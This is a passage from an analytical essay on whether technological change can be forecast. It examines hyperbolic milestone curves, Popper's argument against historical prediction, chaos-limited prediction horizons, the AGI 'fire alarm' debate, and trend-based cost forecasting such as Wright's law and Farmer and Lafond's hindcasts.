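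Several of these dates have passed, so one can check the predictions. With C at 1 and t* at 2027, between three and four more turning points should have followed Panov's last entry by the start of 2026. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, checked his own list in the same way. The exponential fit predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but he had seen none. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts one since then, the emergence of AI in 2023.

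That is evidence against the hyperbola, but Modis decides which events count as milestones, and he prefers a different curve. He thinks that change follows an S-curve and is now passing its fastest point. His earlier version of that curve put the next milestone at 2033, so by his own reckoning AI came ten years early. He now expects the next one around 2050. A quarter of a century without another milestone looks unlikely given how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has been growing, unless everything AI does until 2050 counts as part of the same milestone, which the method allows.

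### What compilers remember

Modis himself raised the most damaging objection, which is that the crowding of milestones near the present may be "simply a matter of perception", because people know more about recent events and fewer old ones stand out. An acquaintance had told him he should have included Facebook among his milestones because it was just as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what the Internet was.

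This can produce exactly the curve that Korotayev found. Suppose turning points have always come once a decade, and the chance that a compiler lists one is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 100 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of an event from 10 years ago. The list will contain as many events from 100 to 50 years ago as from 10 to 5 years ago, because the earlier period is ten times longer. The result is a hyperbola with t* at the date of compilation, although nothing in the world has accelerated. (Historical records of disasters have a similar bias, since people recorded fewer of the early ones.)

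The predicted dates are mostly consistent with this explanation. Modis and Panov drew up their lists in the early 2000s, and the curves fitted to those lists end between 2004 and 2029. One of Adams's two dates was twelve years after he wrote, but the other was more than a century after. Selective memory doesn't explain the population curve, because von Foerster and colleagues didn't choose their data by how important events seemed.

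The high values of R² are also less impressive than they look. Korotayev compares the length of each gap with the time left until t* when the gap began, and that time includes the gap itself. A gap that began 50 years before t* therefore cannot last more than 50 years, while one that began a billion years ago can last hundreds of millions. As many dates as Panov has, scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline (on which each tenfold step back in time takes up the same length), would still give an R² of roughly 0.96. The real lists reach 0.999 because their dates are spaced more evenly along that timeline than random ones, as they would be if compilers tried to pick about one great event for each era.

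Korotayev argues that Modis and Panov, using different sources and different events, could hardly have found the same equation unless it described something real. But if different events produce the same curve, the curve may have little to do with the events. It may instead result from both men looking back from about the year 2000.

Modis now thinks his objection is only partly true. He argues that people will remember the greatest events however old they are, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten such large events. But a compiler can divide recent history more finely without forgetting anything. Modis's original list has three entries for the twentieth century and none between the early Middle Ages and the Renaissance. And if the forecasts depend mainly on six milestones, the billions of years before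 them add very little.

Modis acknowledges that one of his timelines came without dates, so he supplied them, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. A better test would define "turning point" in advance and have people apply the definition in different decades. If memory creates the pattern, a list drawn up in 2050 will point to a singularity after 2050.

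### If population sets the pace

Korotayev doesn't believe the curve will reach infinity either. He points out that population followed the same kind of curve and then left it decades before its end date. He expects technology to do the same, and reads t* as roughly when acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He thinks this slowdown had already begun by 2018.

He links the two curves because, according to Alexey Fomin's calculations, the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each turning point to the next, while the gaps between turning points shrank by about the same factor. The rate of turning points would then be proportional to the population, as one would expect if more people means more inventors.

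If that is right, turning points will speed up much less than the hyperbola implies. Panov's list has a gap of 41 years after 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people. With 8.3 billion, the gap should now be about twelve years. At the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion it would be about ten, and after that it would grow again. Turning points would be more frequent than in any earlier century, but they would not converge on a particular date.

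If machines do the inventing, the pace of invention no longer depends on population. The slowdown Korotayev describes therefore follows from falling population growth only as long as people do most of the research.

### Innovation cycles

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published a theory of cities that offers a different reason for acceleration. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* summarises their findings. Many features of a city, including economic output, patents, wages and crime, grow faster than its population N, in proportion to N^β with β greater than 1. The pace of life, including walking speed, also rises with population.

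If a city uses its output to grow, its growth rate will look something like this (leaving out the cost of upkeep):

dN/dt = aN^β

When β is greater than 1, this is von Foerster's equation again, and the population becomes infinite after a time proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the starting population. No real city has the resources for that, so growth has to stall or collapse unless an innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle of growth. Larger cities have less time to innovate, and if β is 1.15, a city ten times larger has to do so about 1.4 times as often. *War* (2014) quotes the researchers' phrase for this, an "accelerating treadmill of dynamical cycles of innovation".

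This theory supports acceleration better than the lists do, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of history. But it gives less support for a particular date, because each innovation postpones the singularity. Whether the cycles converge on a date depends on how much growth each innovation allows, which the theory doesn't specify.

The infinity also depends on the choice of a power law. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) replaces it with a logarithmic function. Growth is then still extraordinarily fast, an exponential of an exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. The two functions are hard to tell apart over a limited range of city sizes. A more basic difficulty is that the power law comes from comparing different cities at one time. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports that such comparisons do not predict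 how cities grow over the years.

Models in which new inventions combine old ones have a similar weakness. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) found that the number of inventions can become infinite at a finite date if old inventions remain available for new combinations, and even then only under some conditions.

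### Five measures of AI

The most recent attempt to calculate a date, Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), is partly a joke. It includes a countdown to the millisecond, and Pedersen admits the project is "unhinged". Pedersen expects a hyperbola for a reason similar to Kremer's, but with machines in place of people, since better AI helps to build better AI.

Pedersen collected five measures: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major model releases; the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes; and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone having designed them. The model for each was

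y = k/(t* − t) + c

with k and c free to differ between measures.

When Pedersen fitted all five measures together, the best value of t* was infinity. A hyperbola whose end is very far away is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well, so any finite date from this fit would be the latest date the search allowed. Pedersen therefore took each measure separately and looked for a finite date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of "emergent" papers had one, a Tuesday in 2034, so the date depended entirely on that series. When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

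Pedersen concludes from this that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about machines doesn't follow. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so that series could not have curved towards infinity however fast the models improved. The Copilot series had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit those perfectly whatever date it is set to reach infinity. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. Only the time between releases was a fair test, and it showed no sign of a finite date.

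The claim about people is more plausible. Pedersen suggests that the date might mark when surprises from AI exceed people's capacity to process them. But a count of papers measures attention. It will rise if the field hires more researchers or if "emergent" becomes a fashionable word, and one surprising result can lead to hundreds of papers. Dividing by the total number of AI papers would correct for the field's growth but not for fashion.

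### Frequent events and unforeseen ones

Even if turning points are coming faster, they may not be surprising people more often. If Korotayev's equation held exactly, the pace of history would be easy to forecast. Modis notes that people recognised the importance of nuclear energy well before anyone had built a reactor. Neither his list nor Panov's shows what people expected beforehand, so neither can be used to count unforeseen events.

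One can connect the two with an extra assumption. Suppose that turning points fall at random, at the rate C/(t* − t), and that each one ruins every forecast that spans it. A forecast made x years before t* and looking h years ahead then survives with probability

((x − h)/x)^C

With C at 1, a ten-year forecast has a 90% chance of surviving if it is made a century before t*, a 50% chance if made twenty years before, and about a 17% chance if made twelve years before. This would be the early decline in foresight that someone needs in order to treat failed forecasts as a warning, and that Vinge's wall could not provide.

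It also makes a testable prediction. If t* is 2027, turning points should have ruined about half of the ten-year forecasts made in 2007, but only a tenth of those made in 1927. The crash that began the Great Depression came two years after 1927, and the worst of the financial crisis came a year after 2007, but neither event is on either list.

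## The view that decisive inventions cannot be foreseen

Korotayev's curve gives dates for future turning points but does not show what they will be. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could know that in advance. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that people cannot predict the future course of history, because it depends on knowledge they do not have yet. If he was right, decisive inventions have always been surprises, so another surprise is no evidence that a larger change is near.

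### Popper's argument

Popper gave the name historicism to the belief that social science can forecast humanity's future by finding laws or trends in its past. Marxism was his main example, and he had briefly fallen for it himself. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the argument from his preface, which runs roughly like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
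2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes forecasts as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the move to the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Marx's theory that capitalism would collapse could also undermine itself, because publishing it added to human knowledge, and capitalists could read it and change their ways.

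Malthus is a less convincing example than he seems, because a contemporary who expected harvests to keep improving, without knowing how, would have made a better forecast.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step is that people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof, and he offered a formal one elsewhere, using a technique he credited to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. There he argued that a scientist or computer trying to predict its own future results can finish only after the results are in, and that the same is true of a whole society of scientists. Even if the proof works, it covers only results predicted in full. A forecaster may want only partial information, such as a result's rough size, and that can be easier to get. For example, people can work out that 2 to the power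 of 1,000 has 302 digits and ends in a 6 without calculating the whole number.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* has a simpler objection to the short defence. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody knows any of it now. If somebody in 1900 correctly anticipates a discovery of 1950, the definition counts that knowledge as present, not future. The article imagines a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

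The article accepts that people in the next hundred years will probably learn a great deal that nobody expects. But this is a generalisation from the past rather than a logical necessity, and it leaves open how much will be surprising and to whom.

Popper claimed less than his main conclusion suggests. He exempted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen if a government cuts taxes. He also wrote that his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, though that extent is large for a technological transition.

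### The wheel and the prophets

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb illustrates the argument with a Stone Age forecaster who reports to the tribe's chief planner. The forecaster has to predict the wheel or miss nearly everything that matters, but anyone who can describe the wheel already knows how to build one and is on the way to having it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the passage fondly and reads it as a call for humility rather than a ban on forecasting.

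The passage is persuasive partly because a wheel is so simple that describing one is almost the same as building one. For most inventions, these are separate tasks. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, drew flying machines four centuries before anyone flew an aeroplane. The forecaster could also have been useful without describing the wheel. Predicting that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads would have helped a chief decide where to settle, though it would not have covered the potter's wheel or the chariot.

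The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He defines a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, such as the date of the next eclipse. A prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet, so a forecast that depends on discoveries nobody has made is a prophecy even if it uses a lot of science.

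In a talk summarised in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, Deutsch went further and argued that people cannot even attach probabilities to such forecasts, because they don't know the possible outcomes. This seems too strong. Someone can give a probability that doctors will be able to cure Alzheimer's disease by 2040 without listing possible cures, since the only outcomes in question are a cure and no cure. The number may have little evidence behind it, but not knowing how a cure would work does not make it meaningless. The summary also criticises Deutsch for then making detailed predictions about future technology in the same talk.

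Some of Deutsch's followers apply the word "prophecy" much more widely. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* disputes a claim by Brett Hall, a podcaster who popularises Deutsch's work, that all predictions involving people are prophecies. A tenant, for example, can predict quite well how the landlord will react if the rent stops arriving. The essay takes its other examples from Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina. Milei forecast that if the government lifted its currency controls and confidence did not jump, inflation would climb to 150%, or to 450% in a bad case. He has also forecast an economic singularity, without giving a date. The essay accepts the inflation forecast as a legitimate prediction because people can check whether the conditions held and what followed. It counts the singularity forecast as the kind of claim that Popper ruled out.

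Clark's forecast of an AI system that can train its own successor has a clear outcome and a date, which makes it easier to check but not easier to get right. It may still be a prophecy by Deutsch's standard if building such a system requires ideas that nobody has had.

### What forecasters can know without knowing how

Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Popper's argument and Taleb's wheel example are strong against forecasts of how something will be achieved, but much weaker against forecasts that it will be possible.

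As with Deep Blue, people can expect a strong chess player to win without foreseeing the moves, and ratings quantify that expectation. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the available points. However, ratings come from earlier games, and a machine that nobody has built has played none. So the chess example helps people who already know they face a superior mind, but it doesn't help them judge whether or when somebody will build one.

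Nature sometimes provides evidence that an invention is possible. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone understood wings, and human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible. Physical law can also provide such evidence when people use it to work out what a device would have to achieve and to show that nothing forbids it.

Timing and cost are harder to foresee than capability, but they can sometimes be predicted. When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, NASA had not yet decided whether one spacecraft would fly the whole way or a smaller lander would separate in lunar orbit. It chose the lander more than a year later. The landing still met Kennedy's deadline and cost around $25 billion, against an early estimate of about $20 billion. By contrast, physicists have known since the 1950s what a fusion power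 station would do, but one expected date after another has passed without one being built. The Moon landing mostly required engineering on principles that were already understood, whereas fusion researchers kept finding new problems in the physics. Forecasters can also estimate timing by extending a trend, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism as long as the trend lasts.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, countered Popper by pointing out that people sensibly plan for the climate of 2100, even though economic and technological development are unpredictable in Popper's sense. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while forecasts of AI rest on trends, which stop. The difference is real, but warming by 2100 also depends on emissions,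 and so on energy technologies that nobody has invented. Climate scientists therefore make separate projections for high and low emissions. People can reason about AI in the same way, by asking what would follow if a machine could do a particular thing, and Popper's argument does not count against this kind of reasoning.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the mathematician Häggström published his essay as a reply to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, a colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She had argued in a video that fears of AI becoming smarter than people by 2030 are baseless. She said these fears rest on recursive self-improvement, the idea that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than themselves. She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do that, because if people knew, they would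 already have built the smarter machines. She concluded that the idea is pure speculation and gives no rational basis for concern.

This is close to Taleb's argument about the wheel, but Hattiangadi treats the difficulty of forecasting as a reason not to worry. Häggström finds her conclusion ambiguous. She may mean that superhuman AI by 2030 is very unlikely, or that people should ignore the possibility however likely it is. He thinks her argument fails either way, because the only fact about AI it uses is that the technology does not exist yet. If it worked, it would justify dismissing every uninvented technology. It would also justify dismissing the economic growth forecasts that economists have made for decades, since growth comes mainly from new and better technology.

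His main example is nuclear energy. Hattiangadi's reasoning implies that Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was justified. It also implies that Albert Einstein and Szilard were wrong to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in their letter of August 1939, because no such weapons existed.

The history also shows how much a forecaster can know at each stage. In 1933 Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this, and chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until five years later. By August 1939 he had the element but no design for a bomb. The letter correctly warned that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, but added that they might prove too heavy to carry by air, which they did not.

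Häggström is right that the argument proves too much. His nuclear example can't show more than that, because he chose it knowing how it turned out, and people tend to forget warnings about weapons that never appeared. He doesn't claim to have shown that superhuman AI is likely by 2030. For that question, he refers readers to the technical literature on whether automated AI research would become self-reinforcing.

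Hattiangadi's premise also fits badly with how people make AI. Developers design a training process but do not specify the operations the finished system will perform, which is what Clark meant by "more grown than made". They could therefore build a machine smarter than themselves without ever being able to answer her question. Natural selection likewise produced human intelligence without anyone specifying its operations.

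Her argument has some force against the date. Anyone who predicts 2030 needs a reason for choosing that year, and the mere possibility of self-improvement isn't one. Häggström worries more about what happens if people wait for the details. Trial and error has generally worked well for inventors because someone else can improve the design after a crash, but he thinks humanity might not survive its first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

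### Why more knowledge buys little foresight

Another limit on foresight would hold even in a world where nobody ever invented anything. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If the error in the first measurement is ε and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, then after a time t

error = ε × e^(λt)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, so the prediction horizon is

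T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Each halving of the initial error adds ln 2/λ to the horizon, so every extra day of foresight requires the same number of halvings.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a simple rule, in which each second's value is the square of the previous value minus 1.9. Starting from a measurement accurate to one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, a forecaster can predict the sequence for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this only to 74 seconds. Those figures imply that λ is about 0.55 per second, so each halving of the error adds about a second and a quarter. Measuring down to the Planck length, the smallest distance physics allows anyone to measure, would extend the horizon to about three times the original 49 seconds. In an example with three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement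 makes the horizon 5.6 times as long. The paper also cites meteorologists who think that local weather forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data become.

The paper concludes from this, and from a similar argument about searching through possible chess moves, that even machines with immense computing power may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. If so, superintelligence would make the world less strange than Vinge expected. The paper concedes that a small lead can still be worth a lot, since a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that a longer forecast can require exponentially more measurements, but replies that a limit on prediction does not mean that people are anywhere near it. People fall short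 for many reasons besides imprecise measurement, including bad models and too little time to think.

The formula also helps make precise Taleb's claim that feedback loops are making the world less predictable. If more feedback makes errors grow faster, λ rises and the horizon shrinks. Doubling λ in the paper's first example would cut the horizon from 49 seconds to about 25, and measuring a million times more accurately would recover only half of the loss. But nobody has measured λ for human history or shown that it exists.

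Chaos probably matters less for inventions than for the weather. Small accidents determine who invents something and in which year, but several people are often close to the same invention at once. In the spring of 1939, separate groups in Paris and New York found that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, so the chain reaction would have come without Szilard. Even in the paper's chaotic example, a crude measurement is enough to know that the value will always stay between −2 and 2.

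### Whether anything will serve as a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that because inventions are hard to foresee, there would be no moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was clearly close. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. He was answering people who wanted to wait for such a moment before working on AGI's dangers.

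Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. He infers that people are afraid of looking panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving no longer looks foolish.

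Yudkowsky expects there to be signs that AGI is near, but none that everyone accepts, partly because even the inventors of earlier technologies misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Two famous cases cannot show how often this happens, and Fermi's remaining 10% was not a bad forecast. If an event counts as unforeseen only when its forecast probability is below 5%, Fermi's chain reaction does not qualify. But Fermi and Szilard were working on the same problem in the same city, and Fermi thought it would probably come to nothing in the same year that Szilard was warning the president about it. Their disagreement is good evidence for Yudkowsky's narrower claim that people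 will dispute every sign until the end, and also evidence that somebody may read the signs correctly.

A commenter on the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty just before the 1 appears. A person who keeps saying "about twenty more" is making the best possible forecast, and can add that a 1 has a 64% chance of appearing within the next twenty rolls, but gets no warning when it is about to appear. If breakthroughs arrive like this, forecasts do not get worse as a breakthrough approaches, so anyone watching for that sign will see nothing unusual.

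Events since 2017 mostly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists abilities that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing Go and passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test). Machines acquired these abilities without any general agreement that AGI was close. The page's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. More than a year later, Häggström was still answering a colleague who saw no rational basis for concern.

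The researcher Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that alarms of this kind hardly exist, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes groups too slow to react, but she thinks they usually do react eventually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish. For example, after small groups raised concerns, governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and biologists met to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, though no single event had settled the matter in either case. She therefore thinks that the lack of an alarm is no reason to act regardless of the evidence, and that people should assess the evidence as well as they can and correct for the pull towards staying calm.

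Her examples show that people can act without an alarm, which Yudkowsky's essay makes hard to believe, but not that they act fast enough. The ozone layer thinned over decades, so people had time to finish arguing about it. If Yudkowsky is right that signs may stay ambiguous until the last year or two, concern could already be building slowly and people could still act too late.

Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off, and someone else, usually an institution, requires everyone to leave when it sounds. She suggests, not very seriously, that sirens should sound from all buildings when a model called GPT-7 arrives and stop only when the responsible authorities have checked it. A run of failed forecasts could work as an alarm only if people had agreed beforehand which forecasts to count, how many failures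 should set it off, and what to do next.

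## The view that technological change follows predictable trends

People who forecast technology from trends can accept Popper's point that nobody knows the next invention in advance, because they forecast the cost or performance of a whole class of products instead. They treat inventions much as an insurer treats car accidents. Nobody knows where the next accident will happen, but the yearly total is fairly regular. These forecasts can also come with a margin of error, which anyone who treats failed forecasts as a warning sign needs in order to tell a meaningful failure from ordinary bad luck.

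### Experience curves and Moore's law

The best-known early trend of this kind comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that whenever the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for each one fell by the same fraction. This is now called an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = a × x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units built so far and a is the cost of the first. If each doubling of x cuts the unit cost by 20%, w is about 0.32, and after ten doublings a unit costs about a ninth as much as the first.

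*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links the shape of a learning curve to how often problems recur. Where the work is uniform, people soon master it and the curve is exponential. A power law like Wright's appears where rare situations keep turning up, so there is always something left to learn. If that is right, unexpected problems with a fat-tailed distribution can produce a smooth, predictable curve. According to the paper, engineers also use Wright's curve to plan the training of large language models, with units of text in place of aircraft.

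Moore's law depends on time instead of production. In its general form, costs change at a constant exponential rate μ, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper:

cost = c × e^(μt)

The two laws make the same forecasts if production grows exponentially, because production then doubles at regular intervals. But they have different policy implications. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on Wright's law. If only time mattered, it could get the same price by waiting. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast past data only slightly better, and that the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

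### Fifty-three technologies

Some energy sources have not become cheaper over time. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants. The price of solar panels, however, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could reasonably ask why solar prices should not stop falling next while coal gets cheap.

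In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend forecasts by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Costs fell by between about 2% a year for milk and about 39% for transistors. For each possible starting year, they averaged the five latest yearly changes in cost and extended that trend up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

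Their model works with the logarithm of cost, y, and treats it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log of a technology's cost changes by the trend μ plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation K is its yearly volatility. Each change starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock shifts the whole later path.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The τ shocks still to come add up, and since they are independent their variance is τK². The forecaster also has only an estimate of μ, averaged from m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

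error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.15, the figure for solar panels, and the forecaster has data on ten yearly changes and looks five years ahead. The variance is 0.0225 × 7.5, or about 0.17, so the standard deviation is about 0.41. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.41, or about 1.5. If the forecast is $100, the real cost should be between about $66 and $150 roughly two times in three.

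The errors in the 6,391 hindcasts grew with τ at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are correlated from year to year, so that a good year tends to follow another good year. Adding this correlation, with a strength of 0.63, made the model fit across all twenty horizons. The correlation widens the factor in the example from 1.5 to about 1.7, and allowing for uncertainty in the estimate of K widens it to about 1.8.

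They chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, although a direct estimate from the individual records gave only about 0.25. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, it is a good result for such a simple model that a single adjustable number works for forecasts from one to twenty years ahead.

Lengthening the record behind each forecast from four changes to sixteen also reduced the errors, by about as much as it should have if the underlying process had stayed the same. If regime changes had been frequent, the older data would have been more of a hindrance.

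They also found little sign of fat tails in the yearly shocks, but a forecaster can still see what look like extreme surprises. Someone who estimates K from only five changes will sometimes get a figure that is much too low. As a result, about 4% of errors will be more than three times the expected size, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve with a known K. The extra surprises come from the forecaster's short record, but an observer who did not know this could easily mistake them for black swans.

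The choice of data makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no clear improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Well over half of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, the year before an oil crisis drove up the price of the industry's main raw material. The hindcasts for many of these chemicals therefore stop just before the kind of shock that would have tested them hardest.

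### How large a miss has to be

The formula provides a way to test whether a forecast has failed. A cost far outside the expected band suggests that something has changed, but a cost inside it is no evidence of a regime change. In the example, with the factor of 1.7, two standard deviations in either direction give a range of about $34 to $290, so a result of $180 would mean very little, while a result of $400 would need an explanation.

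A band this wide can hide large changes in the trend. If the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year, stopped falling, the forecast error after five years would be about one standard deviation, which is common by chance. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% probability that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which would mean seventeen years without progress. The band also allows for ordinary breaks in trend, because the records used to calibrate it contain several.

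Pooling many technologies makes the test stronger. Among fifty, two or three should fall outside the two-standard-deviation band by luck. If fifteen did, and most of them on the same side, luck would be a poor explanation. (It would not be a hopeless one, since a jump in energy prices could push up many costs at once.)

Recent work suggests that some forecast bands are wider than necessary. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared a separate experience curve for each country with a model in which countries share a global curve and each country's departure from the average follows its own pattern. The two gave equally accurate central forecasts. But the separate curves overstated the uncertainty, so at every horizon except one year the shared model scored better on a measure that rewards narrow bands if they contain the actual outcomes as often as they should. Narrower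 bands would make it possible to detect a real regime change sooner.

Faster progress brings larger errors even when no regime has changed. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose with the speed of improvement, roughly as

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement)

For a technology improving at a rate of 0.1 a year, K is about 0.10, and the simple formula gives a five-year error factor of 1.3. At 0.5 a year, K is 0.40 and the factor is 3. If technological progress sped up in general, forecasters with the same method and skill would make larger errors.

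### Jumps measured in years

Averages over thousands of forecasts provide little information about the rare leap that matters most. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps and reported its findings in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). For each new record on some measure, the group extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate had come at once. For example, if a trend rises by one metre a year, a new record 120 metres above it is a jump of 120 years.

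The group examined 38 trends. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and five more produced clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the best guess by at least ten years, but the trends were too noisy or short for this to be remarkable. According to the project's main page (AI Impacts 2015, last updated in 2021), 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had clear jumps of more than a century. This percentage is an upper limit for technology in general, because the group picked trends it thought likely to jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a jump that size.

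The list includes nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times as powerful. The group found no clear break in the trend for cost per unit of explosive power. An important invention can also leave the obvious trend almost unchanged. Penicillin, for example, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling steeply.

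A jump can also be predictable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times faster than the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the jump to intercontinental missiles in 1957 was similar, and that someone watching the separate trend for rockets could plausibly have predicted it. High-temperature superconductors are a better example of a surprise. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

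The size of a jump also depends on which curve the old trend is assumed to follow. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to the size of British warships. But the size of those warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward, so ship size stopped following the hyperbola, just as population stopped following von Foerster's curve.

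Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes large jumps look small in fast-moving fields. Doubling a quantity counts as a 70-year jump if it had been growing by 1% a year, but only a two-year jump if it had been growing by 40%. At 40%, a 100-year jump would require roughly a 400-trillion-fold increase. The group found no jump of even ten years in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the program AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012. This is decent evidence that AI progress in those areas was continuous, but it doesn't show that progress was slow or that people had time to adjust.

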